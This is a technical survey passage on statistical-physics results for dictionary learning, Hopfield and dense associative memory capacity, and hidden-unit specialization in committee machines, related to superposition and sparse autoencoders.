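2. Average over Y, which couples the copies. The calculation treats corresponding entries of the copies' products WX as jointly normal. The result then depends only on how well the copies agree with one another, which is the average product of matching entries. Physicists call these agreements overlaps too, and they are the order parameters.
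3. Assume that all pairs of copies agree equally well. Because the learner knows the true distributions, the true (W, X) behaves like one more copy. Two numbers remain: A_W, the agreement between estimated and true W, which runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and A_X, which runs from 0 to p.
4. Let r go to 0. This leaves a free energy that depends only on A_W and A_X, and its lowest minimum gives the best achievable errors, 1 − A_W and p − A_X.

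This function can have two minima, one with little or no agreement and one at or near the truth. The amount of data determines which is lower. Suppose the noise variance Δ is tiny. Each of the mN measurements multiplies the weight at the truth by about 1/√Δ. Each unknown has to be right to within about √Δ, which multiplies the weight by √Δ. The minimum at the truth therefore becomes the lower one as soon as measurements outnumber unknowns. This replica threshold is exactly the counting bound, so according to this calculation, typical data determine W with almost the smallest possible number of measurements.

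### What message passing adds

The best estimate is an average over all candidates, and nobody can compute it for large matrices. Message passing approximates it by updating the estimates of W and X in turn, each time treating the remaining uncertainty as normal noise. A few equations, called state evolution, describe its expected progress. Let

V = Δ + p − A_W A_X

be the variance that the current estimates leave unexplained in one entry of Y. The next estimate of W has

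A_W = s/(1 + s), where s = (N/n) A_X / V

and the next A_X is what one can achieve by estimating a single activation from its true value plus normal noise of variance nV/(m A_W). More samples improve the estimate of W, and more dimensions improve the estimate of X.

These equations are easy to solve at the two ends. Close to the truth and without noise, each round multiplies V by

n/N + K/m

which is the ratio of unknowns to measurements. Small errors therefore shrink whenever the counting condition holds. Close to zero agreement, each full round multiplies A_W by Nm/n². A faint initial hint about W fades away unless

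N > n²/m

Between the two conditions, the true feature directions are a stable solution, but the algorithm never reaches them. State evolution amounts to descending the free energy, and when it starts at zero agreement with the true directions, it stops at the nearest minimum even if the other one is lower.

This gives three phases. In the impossible phase, the data do not determine W. In the hard phase they do, but message passing fails. In the easy phase it succeeds. For half as many dimensions as features and no noise, the predicted boundaries are:

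| Density p | Active features per dimension | Samples per feature needed in principle | Samples per feature needed by message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | at least 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.67 | at least 2 |
| 0.317 | 0.63 | 2.7 | no number is enough |

In the last row, message passing cannot recover the activations even if someone supplies W, so more samples do not help.

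In the hard phase, the data determine the feature directions, but no known fast algorithm finds them. An exhaustive search would succeed, but its running time grows exponentially. Based on experience with similar problems, Kabashima and colleagues conjecture that a large class of other algorithms also fails there. If the learner starts with a noisy version of W, the amount of data that message passing needs falls towards the counting bound as that version becomes more accurate, provided p is low enough for recovery with known W.

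Noise in Y removes the sharp boundaries. With p = 0.2 and half as many dimensions as features, the transition has already disappeared when the noise variance is about 5 percent of the signal variance, and the error falls smoothly as the number of samples grows.

Krzakala and colleagues ran their algorithm only on the easier task, where it is given a noisy version of W. In one test, the initial W was about 10 percent wrong, and the errors approached the predicted values as the matrices grew. At finite size, the deviations from the predictions increase with the initial uncertainty about W, so the algorithm could not yet solve dictionary learning itself. It therefore did not demonstrate the easy phase, which was a prediction about very large matrices.

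### Minimising squared error instead

Sakata and Kabashima had earlier applied the replica method to a learner that looks for the W and X with the smallest squared error |Y − WX|², instead of averaging over candidates. The fraction of nonzero entries in X is fixed at θ. This setup is closer to common practice, since many dictionary-learning methods minimise an error under a sparsity constraint.

They found a success solution, which matches the true W and X, and a failure solution, which has no agreement with them. If θ equals the true density, the success solution becomes stable at the counting bound. At p = 0.1 and half as many dimensions as features, the bound is 1.25 samples per feature. To check this, they counted the ways to change W and X slightly without changing WX, in 100 random instances of each size. The count grew like n² below 1.25 samples per feature and only like n above it.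 About n such changes remain at any sample size, because lengthening a feature vector and shrinking its activations to match doesn't change WX.

The failure solution also fits the data perfectly until the number of samples per feature exceeds

(m/n) / (√(m/n) − √θ_F)², where θ_F = θ + √(2/π) v e^(−v²/2)

and v is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability θ/2. In the same example, θ_F is 0.44 and the formula gives about 255 samples per feature, two hundred times the counting bound. It also requires m/n > θ_F. For rare features this is roughly m > 2K log(n/K), the same form as the width at which sparse optimisation recovers the active features when W is known.

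The figure of 255 is probably far too high. Sakata and Kabashima state that their solution is unstable, because the assumption that all copies agree equally well fails for this learner, and they suggest treating the result as an upper bound. A counting argument also suggests that the figure is too high, because once measurements outnumber unknowns, choosing the wrong positions for the nonzero entries should generally leave some error. The Bayesian calculation agrees with their main conclusion that a number of samples proportional to n is enough when features are sparse.

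### The correction

The normal approximation in the second step of the replica calculation treats different entries of WX as independent. Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021) showed in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* that this neglects correlations that still matter in the large-system limit. Three of the paper's four authors had helped derive the original equations.

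The correlations appear only among three or more entries. In the simpler symmetric problem, where the data are a noisy version of WW^T, the first missing term multiplies the residuals of three entries that form a triangle, such as those pairing row 1 with row 2, row 2 with row 3, and row 3 with row 1. Each triangle contributes very little, but the number of triangles grows fast enough to compensate. Maillard and colleagues expand the free energy in powers of the coupling between W, X and the data. Cutting this series off after second order gives the early equations. New terms enter at third order in the symmetric problem and at fourth order in dictionary learning. These corrections vanish in rank-one and other low-rank problems, where the number of features stays fixed as the dimensions grow, so the same approach had worked there.

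The problem is clearest when p = 1, so that every entry of X is normally distributed, and there are fewer features than dimensions. Rotating the columns of W among themselves and applying the opposite rotation to X then changes neither Y nor the probability of either matrix, so no amount of data can identify the true W. Yet the early equations predict exact recovery of both matrices once N is large enough.

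Maillard and colleagues measured the error on the symmetric problem with normal entries, where the best possible estimate of WW^T is known exactly. The early equations fell short of that estimate by a small amount when features greatly outnumbered dimensions, and by more as the ratio n/m fell. The third-order term removed much of the shortfall at large n/m. This is mildly reassuring for superposition, although the test measured recovery of WW^T rather than the feature vectors themselves.

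State evolution uses the same approximation, so it does not predict the algorithm's behavior exactly, even for very large matrices. The condition N > n²/m and the last column of the table are therefore estimates. The counting bound does not use the replica method, so it still holds as a lower limit.

### What has replaced the early equations

Maillard and colleagues conjecture that the complete series would be exact, but they computed only its first few terms. The 2021 paper *Statistical limits of dictionary learning* proposes a replica method that tracks whole spectra of overlap matrices instead of single numbers. Maillard and colleagues regard its formula as plausibly exact for normal noise, but note that nobody had solved it numerically for the cases of interest.

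The clearest picture so far comes from the symmetric problem. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, take

Y = √(λ/m) WW^T + noise

where λ is the signal strength and the entries of W are, in the main example, +1 or −1 with equal probability. They find two phases. When λ is low, knowing that the entries are ±1 is useless. The best estimate of WW^T keeps the eigenvectors of Y and shrinks its eigenvalues, exactly as if W had normal entries, and recovering W itself is impossible. Above a critical λ, the ±1 structure starts to help and W becomes recoverable in principle. In this second phase they conjecture that the early equations are exact after all.

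The results for ±1 and normal entries provably differ at some signal strength. A ±1 entry carries at most log 2 of information, so the information that Y holds about W is bounded, while with normal entries it grows without limit as λ increases. The claim that the two cases coincide up to a single, abrupt transition is inferred from simulations with m up to 60 and half as many features as dimensions.

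The simulations also suggest that the second phase is hard throughout. With m = 40 and n = 28, a sampling algorithm started at the true W beat the eigenvalue method once λ passed about 7.5. When started at random, it did worse than the eigenvalue method, and averaging 32 random starts only matched it. Barbier and colleagues conclude that no easy phase appears at any signal strength, whereas the early papers predicted one for dictionary learning with enough samples. These are different problems, because a higher λ makes WW^T clearer but adds no new sparse activations. The simulations had fewer features than dimensions, whereas superposition involves more features than dimensions.

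It is not known whether a similar transition exists when the unknown entries vary continuously, because the information then has no upper limit. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts a related transition in wide networks with a quadratic activation function, but only for discrete weights. In dictionary learning, the feature vectors are continuous and the activations are partly discrete, since most are exactly zero, so neither result establishes whether a transition occurs there.

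Other recent papers solve related problems. Pourkamali and Macris (2023), in *Bayesian Extensive-Rank Matrix Factorization with Rotational Invariant Priors*, derive estimators for both factors, one of them symmetric, and conjecture that they are optimal. Their method assumes that rotating a factor does not change its probability, which rules out sparse activations. He, Chen and colleagues (November 2026), in *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise*, give a message-passing algorithm for separating a matrix like WX from sparse errors. Its predicted error closely matched simulations with 2,000 rows and columns and a product of rank 600, but the prediction depends on another conjecture, and the algorithm does not split the recovered product into its factors. None of these papers gives a corrected number of samples for finding sparse features.

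### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

For a bottleneck with 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, 20 active on average, the counting bound requires about 102,000 samples. Message passing would need 10 million to get started, or 100 per feature, if the condition for it is roughly right. Researchers can generate as many activations from a language model as they want, so the amount of data should not be the main obstacle for features this frequent.

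The calculations assume that all features are equally frequent, so they don't cover rare features. At the counting bound, each feature in this example is active about 20 times, and a feature a thousand times rarer would most likely not appear in the data at all.

As in the hard phase, the data may determine a feature even when a sparse autoencoder fails to find it. But we cannot use the predicted phase boundary to tell when an autoencoder will succeed. A one-layer encoder cannot match joint sparse recovery, so an autoencoder can fail even in the easy phase.

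Training a sparse autoencoder also requires guessing how sparse the features are. Sakata and Kabashima's formulas show how a wrong guess affects a learner that minimises squared error. In their example, where the true density is 0.1, assuming 0.15 raises the number of samples per feature at which the true solution becomes stable from 1.25 to about 3.8. Assuming 0.2 removes that solution altogether, because the extra nonzero entries give the learner too much freedom. Kabashima and colleagues suggest estimating such parameters from the data during message passing, but leave the analysis to future work.

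The number of features, n, is harder to guess, but these calculations all assume the learner knows it. They do not cover an autoencoder with too few hidden units, which must merge or omit features, or one with too many, which can split a feature into several.

If two features are always active together in the same proportion, Y contains only one fixed combination of their vectors, and no method can separate them, however many samples it has. The theory excludes this case by assuming that every activation is drawn independently. Kabashima and colleagues say that their assumptions about W, X and the noise probably hold in no realistic problem, and they offer the thresholds as a benchmark. When the correlation is weaker, samples in which only one of the two features is active provide most of the information for telling them apart, so the number of such samples matters more than N.

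## What do associative memories with sparse patterns predict?

An associative memory stores many vectors in one set of weights and returns the original vector when given a damaged copy. In the 1980s, physicists worked out how many vectors such a memory can hold before crosstalk ruins recall. Their methods also apply to superposition, except for the most important number in their formulas.

### Recall in a Hopfield network

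The network that John Hopfield introduced in 1982 has N neurons, each either +1 or −1. (In this section, N counts neurons, not samples.) A pattern ξ is one setting of all the neurons. To store P patterns, the network uses the weights

J_ij = (1/N) × sum over patterns μ of ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

so neurons that agree in many patterns excite each other. Rules of this kind are called Hebbian. For recall, the neurons start at the cue S, and each repeatedly takes the sign of its input, the sum over j of J_ij S_j, until nothing changes.

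Kleinfeld (2005), in *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*, starts the network in stored pattern 1 and checks whether it stays there. The input to neuron i is approximately

ξ_i^1 + (1/N) × sum over μ ≠ 1 and j ≠ i of ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ ξ_j^1

The first term is the signal, which is the correct value, and the second is crosstalk from the other patterns. For random patterns, the crosstalk is a sum of about NP terms of ±1, divided by N, so its variance is P/N. A neuron flips if the crosstalk opposes the signal and exceeds 1 in size, which is √(N/P) standard deviations. If a tenth of the cue's neurons are wrong, the signal shrinks to 0.8 of its size while the crosstalk stays the same size.

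The probability of a flip is at most e^(−N/(2P)). P must stay below about N/(2 log N) for the expected number of wrong neurons in a pattern to be less than one. For every pattern to be free of errors, NP neurons must be right instead of N, which roughly doubles the logarithm and lowers the limit to N/(4 log N). Robert McEliece and colleagues derived both limits rigorously in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987).

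The logarithm disappears if we allow a small fraction of neurons to be wrong. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky used the replica method to find a capacity of 0.138N for this case, as *Spectral Inference Methods on Sparse Graphs* (2016) recounts. At that load, the bell curve predicts that only 0.4 percent of neurons flip in the first update. But each wrong neuron weakens the signal to all the others, and above 0.138N the errors build up until the pattern is lost. For 1,000 neurons, the three formulas give capacities of 138 patterns if a few errors are allowed, 72 if most patterns must be perfect and 36 if all of them must be.

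### Why sparse patterns fit in larger numbers

Now let each neuron be 0 or 1, with a fraction f of them active in each pattern. The original rule fails badly here. If a is the average value of a neuron on the ±1 scale, the network can retrieve fewer than 1 + 1/a² patterns, according to *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity*. At f = 0.01, a is −0.98 and the limit is about two. Sparse patterns agree on most neurons, so every other pattern pushes each neuron towards silence. Subtracting the mean activity removes this push:

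J_ij = (1/(N f(1 − f))) × sum over μ of (η_i^μ − f)(η_j^μ − f)

where η_i^μ is the value of neuron i in pattern μ. When the network is in a stored pattern, the signal is 1 − f at active neurons and −f at silent ones, so the two differ by exactly 1 whatever f is. The variance of the crosstalk is fP/N, because only the fN active neurons send any input. Sparse patterns therefore keep the same signal with less noise.

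Suppose a neuron switches on when its input exceeds the silent level by θ, a number between 0 and 1. A silent neuron then switches on by mistake with probability of about e^(−θ²N/(2fP)). For the mistakes to be few compared with the fN truly active neurons, this must be below f, so

P/N < θ² / (2f log(1/f))

When patterns are very sparse, silent neurons vastly outnumber active ones, and the best θ approaches 1. The capacity becomes 1/(2f log(1/f)) patterns per neuron, as Tsodyks and Feigelman found in 1988.

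At f = 0.01, the limiting formula gives 10.9 patterns per neuron, 79 times the dense value. However, a threshold of θ = 1 would silence half of the active neurons, so the best θ is lower. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021) derives a correction that puts the best θ at about 0.61 for f = 0.01, which reduces the capacity to about 4 patterns per neuron. The paper's theory agreed well with simulations of 4,000 neurons at f = 0.02. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) fits measured capacities for seven learning rules with C/(f log(1/f)) and finds that C is typically 0.1 to 0.2. A capacity of 4 patterns per neuron corresponds to C = 0.19, which is within that range and well below the limiting formula's C = 1/2.

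In *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories*, Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2015) study networks of N neurons in which each pattern has about log N active neurons. If the average number of active neurons stayed fixed as N grew, some patterns would have none and would be impossible to tell apart. They show that three different models store on the order of N²/(log N)² of these sparse patterns, far more than the N/(2 log N) patterns that the dense network stores.

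### Information per weight

A sparse pattern also carries less information, about N f log₂(1/f) bits. Multiplying by the number of patterns and dividing by the N² weights cancels f, and the limit is

1/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.72 bits per weight

At f = 0.01, with 4 patterns per neuron, the network stores about 0.33 bits per weight, compared with 0.14 for dense patterns. It holds 29 times as many patterns as a network storing dense ones, but only 2.4 times as much information. Treves and Rolls (1991) found that information per weight depends only weakly on sparseness across a wide class of networks, including ones whose neurons have graded outputs.

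The model of Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, reaches nearly the same limit with weights that are only 0 or 1. It stores pairs of input and output patterns, and a weight is 1 if at least one pair activates the neurons at both of its ends. After P pairs, a fraction ρ = 1 − e^(−f²P) of the weights are 1. During recall, an output neuron switches on only if all fN active inputs reach it. The correct outputs always pass this test, while a silent neuron passes by accident with probability ρ^(fN). Setting this probability to f gives an information content of

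log(1/ρ) × log(1/(1 − ρ)) / log 2

bits per weight. The maximum is at ρ = 1/2, where half of the weights are 1 and each stores log 2 ≈ 0.69 bits.

Palm (1980) calculated in *On associative memory* that a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 such weights can store more than 688,000 bits. A memory that pairs each pattern with itself has symmetric weights, which halves the limit to 0.35 bits per weight. The 2026 benchmark measured 0.37 for this rule at moderate sparsity.

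Stricter recall again lowers capacity. If all pairs must be recalled perfectly, NP outputs must be correct, and since P is nearly of order N², the required number of active inputs triples and the information falls to a third. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) also warn, in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, that large-network formulas overestimate capacity at realistic sizes. In a related model that receives each pattern once, their networks reached only 20 to 40 percent of the predicted capacity.

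### The best possible weights

These capacities belong to particular learning rules. Gardner (1987) calculated how many patterns a network could store with the best possible weights. Each neuron has its own vector w of N incoming weights. If x^μ is the input in pattern μ and y^μ = ±1 is the output that the neuron should produce, w must satisfy

y^μ (w·x^μ)/√N ≥ κ for every pattern μ

where κ is a safety margin. Consider all vectors w of length √N, which form a sphere. Each pattern cuts off the part of the sphere that gives the wrong output, and the Gardner volume is the fraction that survives all P cuts. The replica method gives the typical logarithm of this volume. The order parameter is the overlap between two randomly chosen survivors. More patterns leave fewer and more similar survivors, and at the capacity the overlap reaches 1 and the volume shrinks to zero.

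For dense patterns, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, give Gardner's result as

P/N = 1 / (average of max(0, κ + z)²)

where z is a standard normal variable. With no margin the average is 1/2, so the capacity is 2 patterns per neuron. A margin of 1 lowers it to 0.52. Feng and Brunel compare Hebbian rules with the best possible weights, for both continuous weights and weights that take only two values:

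| Patterns | Weights | Hebbian rule, P/N | Best possible, P/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Continuous | 0.14 | 2 |
| Dense | Two values | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Very sparse | Continuous | 1/(2f log(1/f)) | 1/(2f log(1/f)) |
| Very sparse | Two values | 1/(πf log(1/f)) | 1/(πf log(1/f)) |

The Hebbian rule leaves most of the capacity unused when patterns are dense. It approaches the optimal capacity as patterns become very sparse, but extremely slowly. Feng and Brunel find that Hebbian rules still reach only about a third of the optimum at f = 0.01.

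Gardner's method shows that suitable weights exist, not that a learning algorithm can find them. It also becomes less reliable for nonlinear networks. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan applied it to a two-layer network with ReLU units. They got a capacity of 2.93 when they assumed that all pairs of replicas are equally similar, and 2.66 when they used a less restrictive assumption.

### Stored patterns and feature vectors

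The parts of an associative memory correspond closely to those of the toy model:

| Associative memory | Toy model |
|---|---|
| Neuron (N in total) | Dimension of the bottleneck (m in total) |
| Stored pattern (P in total) | Feature vector (n in total) |
| Cue, or current state | Bottleneck state h |
| Match between state and pattern | Readout w_i·h |
| Hebbian weight matrix J | W W^T |
| Activation threshold | Negative bias |

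If we divide dense ±1 patterns by √N and use them as the columns of W, the Hebbian weights are W W^T, apart from the diagonal. One update of the memory therefore computes W(W^T h) from the state h before taking signs. W^T h measures how well the state matches each stored pattern, and multiplying by W then sums the patterns, weighted by those matches. The toy model omits this second multiplication and applies its bias and ReLU to the matches.

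This changes what counts as noise. During recall only one pattern is present, but the state also overlaps slightly with each of the others, and the memory adds all of these small contributions back in. In the toy model, only active features add crosstalk. For random vectors, the conditions for accurate recall are roughly

- memory: noise variance n/m, so n < m/(2 log m);
- toy model: noise variance K/m, so K < m/(2 log n) when n is much larger than K.

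With 1,000 dimensions, the memory can store at most about 72 patterns, whereas the toy model can represent 100,000 features with 19 active at once at the corresponding threshold. Applying Hopfield's 0.138 patterns per neuron to the toy model would therefore badly underestimate how many features fit.

The sparsity f of a pattern is the fraction of neurons it uses, so f describes the entries of a feature vector and is different from the probability p that a feature is active. Making feature vectors sparse does not by itself reduce crosstalk in the toy model, because random unit vectors with few nonzero entries and random signs still have a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

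Sparse patterns help a memory because each of its neurons makes a yes-or-no decision and few of the answers are yes. In this respect the neurons resemble features, with K = fN of them active. Rearranged, the sparse-pattern limit is

N²/P > 2K log(N/K)

which has the same form as the width needed to recover K active features, with N²/P in place of m.

The limit on information also carries over. Specifying which K of n features are active takes about K log₂(n/K) bits. At K = m/(2 log n), this is 0.72 bits per dimension when n is very large, but only 0.26 for 19 active features out of 100,000 in 1,000 dimensions. A threshold decoder can therefore distinguish exponentially many random features, but the information it gets from each dimension stays bounded, because adding features makes each active one more informative while reducing how many can be active at once.

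### Steeper nonlinearities

A memory could hold more patterns if it suppressed the small accidental matches before adding the patterns back. Dense associative memories, which Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016, do this. ("Dense" describes the model, not the patterns.) They give each state S the energy

E = −(sum over patterns μ of (ξ^μ·S)^q)

and update neurons to lower it. The Hopfield network is the case q = 2. For larger q, each pattern contributes to a neuron's input in proportion to its match raised to the power q − 1. The correct pattern has a match of N and the others have matches of order √N, so a higher power increases the ratio between them. The same effect lets power activations in the toy model store more very rare features.

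Sakurai, Shimokawa and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, compare the signal with the noise for balanced patterns, in which both neuron values are equally likely. Apart from common factors, the squared signal is N^(2q−2) and the noise variance is P(2q − 3)!! N^(q−1), where (2q − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2q − 3. Allowing about one wrong neuron per pattern gives

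P = N^(q−1) / (2(2q − 3)!! log N)

For 1,000 neurons, the capacity is 72 patterns at q = 2, about 24,000 at q = 3 and 4.8 million at q = 4. Replacing the power with an exponential function lets the capacity grow exponentially with N.

A direct implementation needs many more weights to get the extra capacity, one for every group of q neurons, or on the order of N^q. Since P patterns of N bits contain at most about N^q bits, the information per weight doesn't grow. The alternative is to add hidden neurons with ordinary pairwise connections, but in earlier designs of this kind, the number of patterns stored grows at most in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a design whose capacity is exponential in the number of hidden neurons.

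Unbalanced patterns can undo much of the gain. Sakurai and colleagues show that at fixed imbalance the capacity grows only like N^(q/2) for even q of at least 4, and like N^((q+1)/2) for odd q of at least 5. If 30 percent of neurons have the rarer value, the formula for q = 4 and 1,000 neurons gives 500,000 patterns, compared with 4.8 million for balanced patterns. The imbalance gives the crosstalk a nonzero mean, which pushes neurons with the more common value towards flipping. This mean is proportional to P, while the random part grows only like √P, so the mean becomes the main problem when there are many patterns. A threshold that depends on how many neurons are active cancels the mean and restores the higher power of N. Their simulations, with up to 400 neurons, broadly support the theory for the case without this threshold.

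*On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with large capacities* (Löwe and Vermet, 2026) proves that a network of N neurons with interaction power q and a suitable threshold can store at least on the order of N^q/(log N)^q patterns with about log N active neurons each. This is nearly one more power of N than for dense patterns. If q grows in proportion to log N, the capacity grows faster than any power of N. It stays below e^(αN), the exponential capacity for dense patterns, but far fewer sparse patterns exist. The theorems guarantee that any given stored pattern is stable, but not that all patterns are stable at once or that the network can repair a damaged cue.

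A memory can also link vectors that are themselves in superposition. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a single m × m matrix that stores P facts as pairs of vectors, such as one for a country and one for its capital. To recall a fact, the network multiplies the matrix by the first vector and picks the candidate answer that best matches the result. With Hebbian weights and random unit vectors, another stored pair adds noise only to the extent that it overlaps with both the question and the candidate answer. The noise variance is therefore about P/m² instead of P/m. The correct answer has a score of about 1, and the best of the P wrong ones scores about √(2P log P)/m, so recall works if

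P log P < m²/2

The paper cites a proof that the capacity of the best possible matrix has this form, and a conjecture that the constant is exactly 1/2. With 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 46,000 facts, so the number of vectors can far exceed the number of dimensions even though every stored fact adds noise. Storing a fact means specifying one answer out of P, which takes log₂ P bits. At the limit, the matrix therefore stores 0.72 bits per weight, the same as a Hopfield network with very sparse patterns.

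## When do hidden units each take on a single feature?

In an associative memory, a fixed rule stores patterns chosen in advance. Physicists have also studied networks that must learn hidden directions from examples. In the standard setup, one network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. Both are committee machines, which add up the outputs of one layer of hidden units.

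Let the input x have d coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has n hidden units with weight vectors t_j, and the student has m hidden units with weight vectors s_i:

teacher output = sum over j of g(t_j·x)

student output = sum over i of g(s_i·x)

The activation function g is often erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The teacher's vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each teacher unit corresponds to a feature and each student unit to a dimension of the bottleneck, so n and m keep their usual meanings.

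The order parameters are the overlaps R_ij = s_i·t_j between student and teacher units. Together with the overlaps among student units, they determine the average error, which can therefore be calculated without tracking the md individual weights. In the unspecialized state, every student unit overlaps equally with all teacher units, while in the specialized state, each student unit overlaps strongly with one teacher unit and little with the others.

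In interpretability terms, specialized units are monosemantic (each responds to one feature) and unspecialized units are polysemantic (each responds to several). But the unspecialized state is not superposition, because its student units all compute nearly the same thing and it occurs even when m = n and every feature could have its own unit.

### The plateau before specialization

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla derived exact equations for how the overlaps change when d is large and each training step uses a new example. With three units in each network, the student quickly reaches the unspecialized state and the error stops falling. Much later the units specialize, and the error drops to zero.

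On the plateau, every student vector is the same multiple of the sum of the teacher's vectors t_j. The mean squared error is only 0.041, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero, because erf is nearly linear. A straight line explains 95 percent of the variance of each teacher unit's output. The sum of these linear parts depends on the input only through the sum of the t_j, so a single direction can represent all of them. Only the remaining 5 percent distinguishes one teacher unit from another, so specializing reduces the error only slightly.

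The plateau is unstable because small initial differences between a student unit's overlaps grow exponentially, but in large networks the time they take to grow by a given factor is proportional to m. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) finds that when the student has more units than its teacher, the plateau again lengthens in proportion to the number of student units, and afterwards several student units imitate the same teacher unit.

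### How many examples does specialization take?

When the training set is limited, physicists often study equilibrium learning, in which each setting of the weights has probability proportional to e^(−βE), where E is the total training error and β is the inverse of a formal temperature. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) uses the high-temperature limit, where the result depends only on α = βN/(md) for N examples. It sets m = n and fixes the length of every student vector at 1.

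For large m, their formulas reduce to a function of one variable. Let Δ be a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit minus its overlap with any other. The most probable state minimises

αε(Δ) − ½ log(1 − Δ²)

where ε is half the squared error per hidden unit. The second term is a penalty that arises because fewer weight settings have a large Δ. The errors are

- erf: ε = 1/3 − 1/π − [2 arcsin(Δ/2) − Δ]/π
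- ReLU: ε = 1/4 − [√(1 − Δ²) + Δ arcsin Δ]/(2π)

For small Δ, the penalty is Δ²/2. With ReLU units, the error falls by Δ²/(4π), so specialization becomes worthwhile once α exceeds 2π, and Δ then grows smoothly from zero. With erf units, the error falls by only Δ³/(24π), which is smaller than the penalty when Δ is small enough. The unspecialized state therefore remains a local minimum at every α, and the student can specialize only by jumping to a large Δ.

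Oostwal and colleagues also give thresholds for smaller networks:

| Units | Hidden units, m | Specialized state appears at α = | Specialized state becomes most probable at α = | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | Continuous |
| erf | 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | Discontinuous |
| erf | Very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | Discontinuous |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | Continuous |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | Continuous |
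| ReLU | Very many | 6.28 | 6.28 | Continuous |

Multiplying the activation function by a constant also rescales α, so the ReLU thresholds are not lower in any meaningful sense. α is also not the number of examples per weight. For erf units at zero temperature, a replica calculation in *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* puts the switch to perfect generalization at one example per weight. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) finds the same critical value of 2π in a network with a million hidden units.

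The ReLU error does not change if Δ changes sign, so there is a second good solution in which each student unit points away from its teacher unit. This solution works because max(0, z) = max(0, −z) + z. The reversed unit supplies max(0, −z), and the other units together supply z. In simulations with four hidden units, Oostwal and colleagues found both solutions, with similar errors. A student can therefore reproduce its teacher well even if none of its units resembles a teacher unit.

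In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (1993), Schwarze and Hertz had already found a discontinuous transition for units that output only +1 or −1 and decide by majority vote. The unspecialized state stays locally stable however many examples there are, and the time random training moves take to leave it grows exponentially with network size. They also trained a smooth version with three hidden units by gradient descent. Some of the 50 runs specialized while others stayed trapped, so the average error fell smoothly and did not show this split.

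*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) proves the replica formula for such networks under one technical assumption. With two hidden units, specialization begins continuously at 2.04 examples per input dimension. With many units, the specialized state appears at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes the best solution at 7.65. The best achievable error then drops abruptly from a plateau where the student misclassifies 28 percent of inputs.

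Message passing stays on the plateau at least until the number of examples per input dimension is of order m², although about 7.65m would in principle be enough to leave it. This gap is a hard phase, as in dictionary learning, and Aubin and colleagues conjecture that no other fast algorithm does better. They also show that linear networks never specialize. This fits the explanation of the plateau, since only the nonlinear part of the output distinguishes teacher units.

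All these calculations assume far fewer hidden units than input dimensions. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* lets both grow in proportion, with the number of examples proportional to d². The student learns only certain nonlinear combinations of the teacher's weights below a discontinuous transition, above which it aligns with the teacher itself, although practical algorithms may have trouble finding this solution. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) find several transitions as the amount of data increases, so a wide network need not specialize all at once.

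### Fewer student units than teacher units

The case closest to superposition is m < n, where the student has too few hidden units to match each teacher unit with its own. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (2023), Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues analyse this case with unlimited data. Their student also has a trainable output weight a_i for each hidden unit.

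A student with a single erf unit does best with a vector along the sum of all the t_j, length 1/√(2n − 1) and output weight n. Its mean squared error is

L(n) = n/3 − (2/π)n² arcsin(1/(2n))

or about 0.015n when n is large. The short vector keeps the unit in its nearly linear range, and the large output weight restores the scale. The unit therefore reproduces the linear parts of all n teacher units and loses the nonlinear parts.

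With more student units, we can divide the teacher units into groups and let each student unit approximate one group. A student unit copies its teacher unit exactly if the group has only one member, and otherwise averages the group. Because erf is odd, the product of the outputs of two units with perpendicular vectors averages to zero. The groups therefore don't interact, and the total error is the sum of L over the group sizes. Şimşek and colleagues prove that every such arrangement is a critical point of the loss, where the slope is zero in all directions.

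For six teacher units and two student units, the formula gives these errors:

| Arrangement | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Average three, average three | 0.081 |
| Average two, average four | 0.080 |
| Copy one, average five | 0.072 |
| Copy two, ignore four | 1.333 |

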